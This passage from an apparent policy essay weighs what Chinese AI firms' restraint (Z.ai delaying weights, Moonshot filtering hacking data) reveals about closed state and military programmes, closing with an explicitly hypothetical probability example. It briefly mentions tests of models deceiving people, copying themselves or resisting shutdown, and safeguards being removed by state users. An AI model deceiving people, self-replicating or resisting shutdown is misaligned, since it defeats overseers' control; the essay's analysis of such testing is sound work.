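Z.ai's motives are similarly hard to judge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. It had released them by 22 October. A company that delays a release in a fast-moving market loses attention and users, so the delay suggests real concern. But customers have to buy access from Z.ai until the weights are out, so the company may also have had a commercial motive.

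Regulation probably explains the companies' care over content, and the lack of regulation, together with cost, explains most of their poor record on frontier tests. Business interests and concern about safety explain the two cases of restraint on hacking about equally well. It would be much stronger evidence of concern about safety if a company filtered data even though this clearly lowered its coding scores, or permanently held back its best model while a rival released a similar one.

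### What company conduct says about closed state programmes

Little of this applies to a military laboratory or an intelligence agency, because they don't share Moonshot's reasons for restraint. Moonshot removed hacking material because strangers would download the model. An intelligence agency chooses its own users and may want the skill that Moonshot tried to reduce. It also has no foreign customers to reassure and no reason to publish a score.

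Moonshot must also have trained a version that solves 90.5% of the tasks, or it could not have made the comparison. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Nothing public suggests that an agency has asked for the unfiltered version, but filtering the public version would not stop a state user from getting the unfiltered one.

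The draft export list would prohibit the export of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs and key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The drafters evidently think that such agents exist or soon will. The list is meant to stop the technology from leaking abroad, so it doesn't show whether anyone tests the agents for loss of control.

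Closer links between companies and the state would make company conduct somewhat more informative. The House committee's report has one annex on Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber operations branch, and another on state support for AI developers. American officials have also accused Alibaba and DeepSeek of helping the military. Z.ai and Alibaba deny the allegations against them. If a military unit did use Z.ai's models, outsiders could learn something from Z.ai's tests about the model the unit started with, but the tests would not cover what the unit did next, which could include retraining the model or removing its safeguards.

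The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best exception. It has published tests of whether models deceive people or copy themselves, so at least one part of the state's research system takes frontier risk seriously in practice. But it is an open institution that wants foreign readers and partners, so it is a poor guide to what closed ones do.

Several kinds of evidence would say more about the closed programmes:

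- a police or military tender that requires suppliers to test models for dangerous capabilities or resistance to shutdown
- a contract showing that a state buyer accepted a model with its safeguards in place
- a paper in which a military institute reports such tests on its own systems
- a report through the US–China incident channel about an accident in a state laboratory

The tender is the most realistic of these to look for, because the Chinese military publishes some of its procurement notices and foreign researchers already read them. It would also be much stronger evidence than Moonshot's restraint, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular closed programme tests seriously for frontier risk. If the chance of seeing Moonshot's restraint is, say, 50% when the programme does this testing and 45% when it doesn't, the restraint raises the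 estimate only to about 22%. A tender for such tests from that programme might have a 20% chance of appearing in public if the programme tests seriously and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so finding one would raise the estimate to about 71%.
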